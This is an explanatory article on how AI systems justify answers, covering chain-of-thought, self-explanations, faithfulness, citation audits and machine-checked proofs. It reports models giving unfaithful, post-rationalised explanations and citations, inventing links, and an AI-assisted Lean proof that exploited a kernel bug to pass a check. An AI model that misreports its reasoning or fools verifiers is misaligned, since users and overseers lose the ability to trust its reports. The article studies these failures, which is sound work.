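# How an AI system can justify its answers, opinions and decisions, and how people can check the justification

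## What it means for an AI to justify an answer

An AI system justifies an answer when it gives the reader grounds for accepting it. These can be a cited page, a proof, a stated confidence, written reasoning or an account of how the system reached a decision. Researchers have wanted programs to do this for half a century. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. A language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text, has no such rules to list. Most of the difficulty arises because it can produce a convincing list anyway.

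In an invented example, a user names a painkiller and a blood thinner and asks an AI assistant whether she can take them together. The assistant says no, cites a page on a hospital website, and says it is 90% sure. It gives three reasons: the painkiller also slows clotting, it irritates the stomach lining, and it raises the level of the blood thinner in the body.

She can ask three questions about this reply. Is the combination dangerous? Did those three reasons produce the "no"? Can she tell from what is on her screen whether the answer is right? With a good pharmacist, the answer to all three questions is usually yes, because the reasons are sound, the pharmacist was thinking of them, and the reference book is on the counter. With a language model, the answer to any one of them can be no while the others are yes, because of how the model generates text.

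### From question to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

Suppose that after the user's question the model gives "No" a probability of 0.8 and "Yes" 0.1, and the software picks "No". The model generates the rest of the response with "No" already in its input, so the three printed reasons can't have caused the "No". At best they describe something in the computation that did. The "90%" is also generated text, and it need not match the 0.8. Some assistants search the web first and add the pages they find to the model's input, so the linked hospital page could have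 shaped the answer. Without a search, the model generates the link from what it learned in training.

Most leading models now write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Technically, there is little special about this text. The essay *what is reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. One marker opens the reasoning, another opens the answer, and software sends the reasoning into a separate stream. Because the chain of thought comes first, it is part of the network's input when the network computes the answer. It can therefore influence the answer, which reasons written afterwards can't do, but experiments have found cases where it didn't.

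Users of the big commercial models rarely see the raw chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, no setting returns it. Developers can get a summary or an empty field, and the newest models return the empty field by default. A different model writes the summary, so a user who opens the assistant's "thinking" panel reads one model's condensed version of another model's text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide that covers GPT-5.5, describes much the same arrangement, with a summary only on request. Anthropic says it withholds the raw text to prevent misuse. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI's reasons in 2024, which were user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the reasoning.

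Now she asks, "Why did you say that?" The application sends the model the conversation, ending with her new question, and the model generates a reply token by token, as before. The system keeps no record of what produced the "No", so the model can't look it up. The network does process the earlier words again, so some of the same intermediate numbers recur and the reply could be accurate. But nothing in the procedure ensures that the reply describes those numbers accurately. The reply is a self-explanation, which is a model's own statement to the reader of why it answered as it did.

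By the time a user asks for an explanation, even the earlier chain of thought may be gone. OpenAI describes its models as discarding reasoning between turns of a conversation. From GPT-5.6 on, developers can send the earlier reasoning back, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, while older ones drop it. If an application switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 partway through a conversation, the earlier reasoning is also dropped, and one model has to explain another's answer. If the earlier reasoning is kept, the model can reread it. The user may not be able to, since several Claude models might refuse to print their internal reasoning in the reply, according to Anthropic.

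### Faithful, plausible, verifiable

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) sharpens the definition of plausibility by specifying that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the answer is correct or the explanation is faithful. A third property, verifiability, comes from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023). An explanation is verifiable if it lets a person determine whether the answer is correct.

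The reasons in the medicines example can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose the user wrote that she was worried about mixing the pills, and the word "worried" tipped the model towards "no". The three medical reasons are plausible, since they convince her, but they aren't faithful, and if the link is dead they don't help her check anything either.

Suppose instead that an engineer's tool prints a list of scores showing that the word "worried" had most of the influence on the answer and the names of the drugs had little. Even though the list is accurate, it wouldn't convince anyone that the pills are dangerous or help her find out whether they are.

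Some justifications are only verifiable. For example, an assistant might first decide that a user can't take two medicines together, then fetch the manufacturer's leaflet and quote the passage on them, which permits the combination. The user reads it and sees that the answer was wrong. The quotation allowed the user to judge the answer, but it didn't convince them of it and had no part in producing it.

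Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even careful readers can't spot an unfaithful explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. As an example, they imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

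Nobody can observe the decision process directly, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, so researchers test explanations with indirect measures. These measures rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that, at minimum, a test must be able to refute the explanation. A simple test for the medicines answer is to ask again without the word "worried", an altered input that researchers call a counterfactual. If the answer changes to "yes", the three medical reasons didn't fully explain the original answer. If it stays "no", the word "worried" wasn't decisive, but that doesn't establish that the three reasons produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg want degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict, because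 every explanation simplifies, so someone will always find an input on which it fails.

Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than its verifiability. They use a maze as their example. If an AI claims that a way out exists and draws the path, a person can confirm the claim by following the path, regardless of how the AI found it. Most explanations don't make the answer this easy to check. If a system highlights the words that led it to call a film review positive, the reader still has to read the review to check that it is.

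A faulty justification doesn't show that the answer is wrong. If a proposed path through a maze runs through a wall, there may still be another way out. Likewise, if the hospital page in the medicines answer turns out not to mention the painkiller, the user has lost her evidence for "no" without gaining any for "yes".

### Reasons that support and reasons that move

Philosophers make a similar distinction for people. Normative reasons favour an action, while motivating reasons are the ones the person acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity is a reason in favour of the tax, but the government may pass it because a few ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit. On the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view, the distinction is between two questions, whether a reason is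 good and whether anyone acted on it, rather than two sorts of reason, so the same reason may answer both. Health data could show a voter whether reducing obesity is a good reason for the tax, but not whether the government acted on it.

The same thing happens with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* recounts a case that Keith Lehrer published in 1971. A lawyer's client has, on all the evidence, committed seven murders, and everyone assumes he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in card readings, and a reading convinces him that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves this. He recognizes that the argument works, but the crimes are so grisly, and he wants so strongly to have the killer of all eight found, that it could never have convinced him by itself.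 He keeps his belief only because of the cards. Lehrer held that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, since a man who believes something solely because of the cards doesn't seem to know it.

A jury could ignore this dispute, because it can check the lawyer's argument for itself. But the dispute matters a good deal to the lawyer's next client, who will be relying on the cards. An assistant is in the same position as the lawyer if its three reasons are true but played no part in producing its answer. This user comes to no harm, but the next one could be harmed after asking about an equally dangerous pair in a cheerful tone. Fok and Weld allow for this when they grant that faithful explanations may help a person learn over time what a system can and can't do.

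We can ask whether a language model's justification is faithful even if the model has no reasons of its own, because faithfulness concerns what caused the output. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts Bobby, who expects to meet an old friend again because a fortune cookie told him so, with Jessie, whose brain lesion made some beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why Jessie has the beliefs, but it isn't her reason for them. Perhaps a model is always like Jessie, but a worried tone can still cause its output, whether or not the tone counts as anybody's reason.

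A source can also deserve belief without offering reasons. David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. In 1979, Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. The best-known objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) is Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. Although the process is reliable, BonJour's intuition is that Norman isn't justified in holding this belief.

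An assistant that was right about 99 drug pairs in 100 and never gave a reason would be a little like Norman, except that other people could test it and record how often it was right. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough on its own to justify its answers. The user in the example hasn't seen such a record, only the assistant's own figure of 90%.

A person cannot rely on an AI system's word as she might on a pharmacist's. A pharmacist who answers her question takes responsibility for the answer. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model picks up traces of such testimony from its training text but does not become a speaker who takes responsibility for what it asserts.

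### What could stand behind different outputs

How much justification she can reasonably ask for depends on what the assistant has produced. The claim that the leaflet warns against this pair is factual, and she can check it by reading the leaflet. The claim that the pair is dangerous is also factual, but it rests on trials and case reports that she probably can't assess herself, so she has to rely on a source that has assessed them. Her evidence is then only as good and as current as that source.

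A derivation is easier to check than a factual claim. If a leaflet allows 10 milligrams per kilogram and a child weighs 24 kilograms, the limit is 240 milligrams, and anyone can redo the calculation without trusting whoever did it first. People can also check a mathematical proof, or run a program's tests to see whether it passes. The dosage calculation can't confirm the figure of 10 milligrams per kilogram, which is a factual claim.

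A forecast can't be checked against the outcome when it is made. Suppose an AI assistant gives a 90% chance that a patient can stop taking her blood thinner by March. If she can't, the forecast may still have been a good one, because outcomes given a 90% chance should fail to happen about one time in ten. Judging the assistant's stated confidence therefore requires many forecasts. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right, so about nine in ten of the answers given at 90% confidence should turn out true. Some uncertainty will remain however good the system gets. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical files, one of whom repays while the other defaults, and nothing in the files could have told them apart.

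Value judgements are harder to check. "A week of pain relief isn't worth a small risk of bleeding" depends partly on facts people can check, such as how small the risk is, but no observation will settle the rest. For questions with no right answer available, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing whether a model's recommendation stays the same as the question changes. They ask the model an either-or question repeatedly, then reorder or reword the options, then add detail to the situation, and finally move to broader or related situations. A recommendation that changes at the first or second step gets no warrant, and one that changes only when detail is added gets conditional warrant. The two highest grades go to recommendations that stay the same despite the added detail, and the top grade is for those that also carry over to other situations.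 On 100 such questions, higher grades went with more agreement among independent human judges for all seven models tested, and the link was statistically significant for six. This is some evidence that the grades measure something real, but not that the advice is good, because a model with a consistent prejudice would pass every step.

The last case is decisions about people. Suppose an insurer's system refuses to pay for a safer painkiller for this patient. She can ask whether the facts about her are correct, whether the rule exists and covers her case, and whether patients like her got the same result. She also has a claim to know what actually produced the refusal. If the system refused because of her postcode, she has been wronged, even if a valid rule would have led to the same outcome. Citing the rule afterwards does not undo that wrong, whereas citing a leaflet can justify an answer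 about a drug even if the model reached it for bad reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in that situation.

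## Cited sources and quotations

A link to a source, such as the hospital page in the medicines answer, is the most familiar kind of evidence that an AI assistant offers. It also looks like the easiest to check, since the user only has to click on it, but how much she learns depends on how the link got into the answer.

### From search to link

An assistant with web search starts by turning the question into search queries. According to Popular Science, Google's Gemini splits a complicated question into several smaller searches and combines the results. Software then fetches the pages, cuts them into passages, scores each passage against the question and puts only the best few into the model's input. Engineers call this procedure retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used a typical setup in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A program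 cut Wikipedia into 100-token passages and picked the 30 that best matched the words of the question. A neural network re-ranked those 30, and the top five went to the model.

The model writes the answer with the passages in its input. It is instructed to end each sentence with the number of a passage, and software turns the number into a link. The model generates this number like the rest of the text, so it can point to a passage that had nothing to do with the sentence. Some models write out the web address themselves, and that address may not exist.

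Other systems add the links after the model finishes its answer, using a second search for pages that match its sentences. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, because a page found after a sentence was written can't have shaped it.

"Deep research" tools, which write long reports, have more steps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles, each filled by a language model. A searcher condenses web pages into summaries and excerpts, a researcher turns those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report from the notes. A mistake in the notes can reach the report with its citation still attached.

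A citation can fail in five ways, listed here from easiest to hardest to detect: the page may not exist, it may not contain the quoted words, it may not support the sentence that cites it, the model may not have used it to produce its answer, or the page itself may be wrong.

### Dead and invented links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested more than 220,000 links from AI answers. They requested each page and looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link as invented if the archive held no copy from any date, since a copy would show that the page had once existed.

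Ten systems answered a benchmark of 100 research questions. By this measure, they invented 3–13% of their links, and 5–18% of their links were dead, either because they were invented or because they had stopped working. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented the fewest. The deep-research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the most and also cited the most, with 113 links per question. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models had ever worked, which suggests that these models were composing addresses rather than copying them from search results. OpenAI's deep-research agent had a higher share of dead links than any of those four, but about two-thirds of its dead links had once worked.

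Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, which seems too confident because a real page missing from the archive also counts as invented. The ten systems are also old, and dead links are rarer among newer models. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, and for 12 of the models more than 94% of the links worked. GPT-5.4 had one failure in 2,159 checks.

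Dead links are also easy to repair. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line link checker and let three models call it, and replace any link that failed, while they answered 435 questions from experts in many fields. In the final answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These results slightly understate the share of dead links, because paywalls and blocks against automated visitors kept the checker from classifying 10–20% of the links. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of the unclassified pages in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each figure. The tool's usefulness also depends on the model acting on its results. GPT-5 nano, a small model, called the checker but kept proposing the links that had just failed, so 7.5% of the links in its final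 answers were still dead.

### Quotations that match and quotations that help

A program can check that a quotation is verbatim by searching the source for the same string of characters. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system built around this idea. The model had to put its quotations in a special format so that a program could check them this way. Human raters judged whether the quotation supported the answer. Menick and colleagues then trained a second model on those ratings and used its scores to pick the best of several candidate answers, to train GopherCite further, and to make it decline a question when it lacked a good enough answer.

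Large models now copy text almost perfectly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines and 222 questions that the guidelines could answer. The models had to follow every claim with a verbatim quotation. All 1,065 quotations from Claude Opus 5 matched the source, ignoring differences in formatting. Small models did much worse, and about a third of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini didn't match.

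A quotation can match the source without supporting the claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The rate of full support was 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5 mini, which had the highest rate.

In most of the failures, the quotation supported part of the claim. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quotation confirmed the aspirin and the dose but not the twelfth week. Claude's quotations fully supported 37.1% of its claims and at least partly supported 97.7%. Zhang and colleagues also searched the guideline sections that each model had received and found full support there for 85.1% of Claude's claims. Claude had usually based the claim on the guideline and then quoted too little of it. That is a much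 milder fault than inventing the claim, but a clinician who wants to confirm the twelfth week still has to find it in the guideline.

In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave three models the abstracts of 200 cancer trials. They asked the models to classify each trial by whether it admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease, both or neither, and to copy out a supporting passage. Depending on the model, 83–91% of all runs produced a quotation that matched the abstract. Most of the other runs had no quotation, usually because the model had declined to classify the trial. Of the quotations given, about 97–99% matched. But when language models judged whether each quotation supported its label, they accepted only 48–79%, depending on which model had quoted and which was judging.

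Those judges received the label and the quotation but not the abstract, so they may have rejected some quotations that make sense in context. Gemini 3 Flash classified the trials most accurately, with 91% right, but the judges accepted only 48–59% of its quotations, the lowest share for any model. A weak quotation therefore did not prove that the label was wrong. For Claude Opus 4.5, though, the judges' rejections did help identify wrong labels. Its score on a standard accuracy measure (1 is perfect) rose from 0.78 to between 0.86 and 0.92 after the researchers discarded the predictions that the judges had rejected, around 30% of the total.

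### Citation recall and precision

Auditors usually report support with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Suppose the medicines assistant writes four sentences with five citations:

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| Taking both medicines raises the risk of bleeding. | A, B | A and B both confirm it |
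| The painkiller irritates the stomach lining. | C | C confirms it |
| It raises the level of the blood thinner by 40%. | D, E | D gives the 40% figure; E covers how to store the tablets |
| Paracetamol is safer for most people. | none | |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 80%. The missing citation for paracetamol lowers only recall, and the useless citation of page E lowers only precision.

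Small differences in how strictly the auditor judges support can change the scores a good deal. If page D reported a rise but not the 40% figure, the third sentence would no longer be fully supported, and recall would drop to 50%. Precision would drop to 60%, unless the auditor gave credit for partial support.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations of four early AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, but its recall was 58.7%. YouChat's recall was 11.1%.

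Language models now do most of the judging of citations, which allows much larger audits but makes the results depend on what the judging model is given. In the reports that Onweller and colleagues collected, most links worked and led to pages on the right topic. But for the eleven leading commercial models, the cited page supported the facts in the sentence citing it only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time.

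The 39–77% is best taken as a harsh estimate, because several features of the audit could have lowered the scores. The judge of whether a page was on topic received only 5,000 characters of it. Onweller and colleagues give no such limit for the judge of facts, but if one applied, any fact beyond it would have counted as unsupported. They also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so a single link at the end of a paragraph had to support the whole paragraph. The judge also failed any citation it was uncertain about.

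The results of their second experiment are harder to attribute to the judge. They varied the cap on a model's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150. As the cap rose, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. The judging rules stayed the same, so they can explain the fall only if the longer searches also led to reports with sparser citations. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which source contained what.

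Hirsch and colleagues' findings fit that explanation. They checked the output of each role in three open-source research systems against the material it had received. Searchers that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sentences. The searcher in one of the systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, summarised all the results of a query together and made mistakes in 62% of sentences.

They also found that 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material didn't support. In the rest, the material contained the statement, but the orchestrator had taken it from an uncited note, dropped the citation or kept only some of the citations it needed. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it excerpts from the sources instead of notes raised citation recall by about five percentage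 points.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

More people see AI citations in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, than anywhere else. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026 by searching for trending topics. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages.

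The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of all claims, no page mentioned the claim; for 2.7%, a page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the pages conflicted with one another. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The 11% is a share of claims, although Popular Science reported it as a share of results. About 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

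The true rate may be lower because Xu and colleagues didn't collect social media posts or videos, which many overviews cite. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. They also counted weather forecasts as errors when the cited page had changed before they saved it.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result for health. They put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited page supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

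Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims, but they measured something different. They accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues looked for support in the pages attached to that particular statement. Xu and colleagues also had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used long, realistic questions of the kind that patients ask chatbots. Agnoli and colleagues' classifier was stricter than their human coders, but the 56.7% includes a correction for that. Their audit is closer to what someone would experience when checking a sentence by clicking the link beside it.

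### Did the model use the page?

A model can cite a page that supports its answer even if it didn't use the page to produce that answer. Wallat and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of Germany, which any model can answer from its training. If a retrieved passage contains "The capital of Germany is Berlin", the model may cite it because it took the answer from there, or because it already had the answer and the passage fits. The output is the same in both cases. They call the second kind of citation post-rationalised.

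To tell the cases apart, researchers have to change the model's input and run the model again. One test changes the relevant fact in the cited document. In the medicines example, an engineer could edit the leaflet so that it permits the combination. If the assistant still answers "no" and cites the leaflet, the leaflet wasn't the basis for the answer. Another test removes the leaflet. An unchanged answer shows that the assistant didn't need the leaflet, but this is weaker evidence that it didn't use it, since the assistant may have turned to another page or the model's memory only after the leaflet was removed. A third test adds irrelevant material, which the assistant shouldn't cite if its answer stays the same.

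Wallat and colleagues ran a version of the third test on Command R+, a model that Cohere trained specifically to cite sources. They took a short phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The model now cited the altered passage in 57% of cases if it had originally marked the passage as relevant, and in 12% of cases if the passage was random.

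Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one of their examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then pasted the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from that answer onto the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

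The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These figures aren't comparable with the 57%, because Wallat and colleagues used a different model and counted only the answers in which the pasted phrase reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, because they found that the phrase reappears in 60–74% of answers even when nobody has pasted it anywhere.

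Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training helps. Three research groups had each trained the same Qwen model to search and answer questions, rewarding it whenever its final answer was right. On the Wikipedia-based questions, the three trained models moved their citations about as often as the original, and on the other set one of them did so slightly more often. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, so a small benefit remains possible. The result isn't surprising, because a right answer earned the full reward even if the model cited the wrong passage. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave all the models a fixed set of five passages, and the trained models might cite differently when they run their own searches.

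The test shows that matching words can be enough to make a model cite a passage, even when a better source is available. It doesn't show that the original answer came from memory, since the model may well have used the Ledger passage the first time. Khan and Bhuyan also admit that once the words are in the cartoon passage, a model told to answer only from the passages might fairly cite it. They haven't checked how often this explains a moved citation.

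### Does it matter if the page supports the claim?

This matters very little to a user who opens the page, understands it and finds the claim there, because she can see the evidence herself, as with the path through Fok and Weld's maze.

Wallat and colleagues are more worried about fields such as law and medicine, where a reader may not be able to tell whether a long technical document supports the claim. The reader then has to trust that the system drew its answer from the document. Many users also have to trust this because they don't open the cited page.

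A second problem is selection, because the user sees the page that agrees with the answer but not the pages that the search passed over. Suppose a system decides on its answer first and then looks for support, and that it can find a supporting page for 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Seeing a supporting page then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 95/60, or about 1.6. If the system reads first and drops claims that the pages contradict, it might still have a supporting page for 95% of its true claims but for only 10% of its false ones, and the same citation would multiply the odds by 9.5. These numbers are invented, but the web is large enough to contain a page supporting almost any claim.

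A third reason to care is that sources get corrected. If a manufacturer adds a warning to its leaflet, an assistant that works from the leaflet will change its answer, but one that answers from memory may keep giving the old answer and even cite the new leaflet for it.

### Is the source right?

None of these checks helps if the page is wrong or out of date. Zhang and colleagues say this about their own test, which would give full marks to a quotation from a superseded guideline.

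Auditors mostly assess cited sources indirectly, by rating the websites. Xu and colleagues used a credibility score for news sites that runs from 0 to 1. Pages cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same search page. But half of those ordinary results came from platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. The top three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the pages cited in the overviews.

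Agnoli and colleagues compared the sources that the overviews cited for health questions with Google's top five results. The overviews cited commercial health publishers more often and academic and government sites less often, and their sources did worse on four of six criteria. The criteria include whether a page names a qualified author, lists its references and gives a date, but a page can meet them all and still be wrong about a drug.

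Agnoli and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4.1 grade the content of the overviews. It used lists, written by physicians, of what a good reply to each question should and shouldn't contain. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful statement, 22.2% of the overviews contained it.

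Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate than the others. Some of this may be measurement error, since automatic judges gave both scores and errors in either would hide a weak link. But there are also good reasons to expect a weak link. An overview can faithfully repeat an inaccurate page, or give sound advice from the model's training and cite a page that doesn't contain it. It can also have support for every sentence but leave out a symptom for which the patient should go to hospital.

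## Proofs, executable checks and arguments between models

A reader who checks a citation still has to trust the cited page, but she can confirm some answers using only what is on her screen. Suppose a user asks an assistant for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051. To find them by hand, she could divide 8051 by each prime in turn, and she would try 22 primes before reaching 83. But if the assistant answers "83 × 97", she can confirm it with one multiplication, whether the model tried the primes in turn, noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7², or guessed.

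### Evidence that stands apart from the model

A short certificate can also show that a number is prime, even though there are no factors to show. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt found how to do this in 1975. For example, dividing the powers of 3 (3, 9, 27 and so on) by 7 leaves the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which are all the possible remainders except zero. This can only happen when the number we divide by is prime. If it had smaller factors, the powers would skip the remainders that share a factor with it.

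Listing all the remainders for a large number is impractical, but a Pratt certificate makes it unnecessary. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 474,397,531 is prime. Claude ran a small program and answered yes. When pressed, it produced a Pratt certificate consisting of the number 46,305,020 and the factorization 474,397,530 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³. A computer can check this certificate in an instant with five calculations. It first raises 46,305,020 to the power 474,397,530 and confirms that the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 474,397,531. It then divides the original exponent by 2, 3, 5 and 251 in turn, and confirms that none of the four smaller powers leaves a remainder of 1.

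Bowers and Ludäscher want AI systems to attach evidence of this kind to their answers wherever they can. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone discovers a claim and what justifies it. If the certificate passes, the number is prime, and an account of how the model found the number does not further justify the claim. The same is true of the path through Fok and Weld's maze.

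But the argument covers only that one claim. If the model gives an answer about the next number without a certificate, the valid certificate for 474,397,531 is no evidence that the answer is correct.

### What a proof checker checks

Most mathematical claims need a longer argument than five calculations. People and AI systems can write such arguments in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. The author first writes the theorem as a formal statement, then supplies a proof. Lean translates the proof into basic logical steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Because of this check, any tool can help write the proof, including a language model.

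The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains what a reader still has to trust, including the kernel and the axioms, which are assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. Lean has three standard axioms, and a command lists every axiom behind a theorem. The list matters because an author can add other axioms, and someone who adds the conclusion itself as an axiom gets an accepted proof in one line. The word "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing proof, also appears in the list as an axiom.

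The manual treats an unreviewed AI-generated proof as if its author were trying to cheat, and recommends checking it with a tool named Comparator. A trusted person writes a file containing only the theorem's statement and definitions, and the AI submits a second file with the proof. Comparator builds the proof in isolation, confirms that both files state the same theorem and rejects any axiom outside the permitted list. It can also run the proof through several kernels written by different people.

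Even the kernel can accept a false proof. The Collatz conjecture holds that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

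Comparator would not necessarily have caught it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* notes that nanoda, an independently written checker, didn't have the same bug. But Kumar showed that one file could exploit the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda at once. Using several checkers makes an accidental error very unlikely to slip through, but it gives less protection against a proof built to fool all of them.

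### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose an assistant claims that 8051 isn't prime and offers a Lean proof that there are natural numbers a and b such that a × b = 8051. The proof takes a = 1 and b = 8051. It is valid, but it doesn't show that 8051 isn't prime, because the same proof works for every prime. The statement should also have required a and b to be greater than 1.

A formal statement can also misstate a theorem by claiming too much. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Such a mistake is less dangerous than a statement that is true but too weak, because no proof of a false statement will pass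 the check.

A Lean expert would spot either error in seconds, but most research theorems depend on many definitions. Xena describes how the company Axiom used AI to produce a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the proved statement means, and Xena reports that nobody was known to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups on the list. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it.

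That is decent evidence that the definitions don't leave a real group off the list, because an omission would make the theorem false, as with Fermat and zero. But if the definitions let in extra groups that don't belong, the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true, and the proof would still pass.

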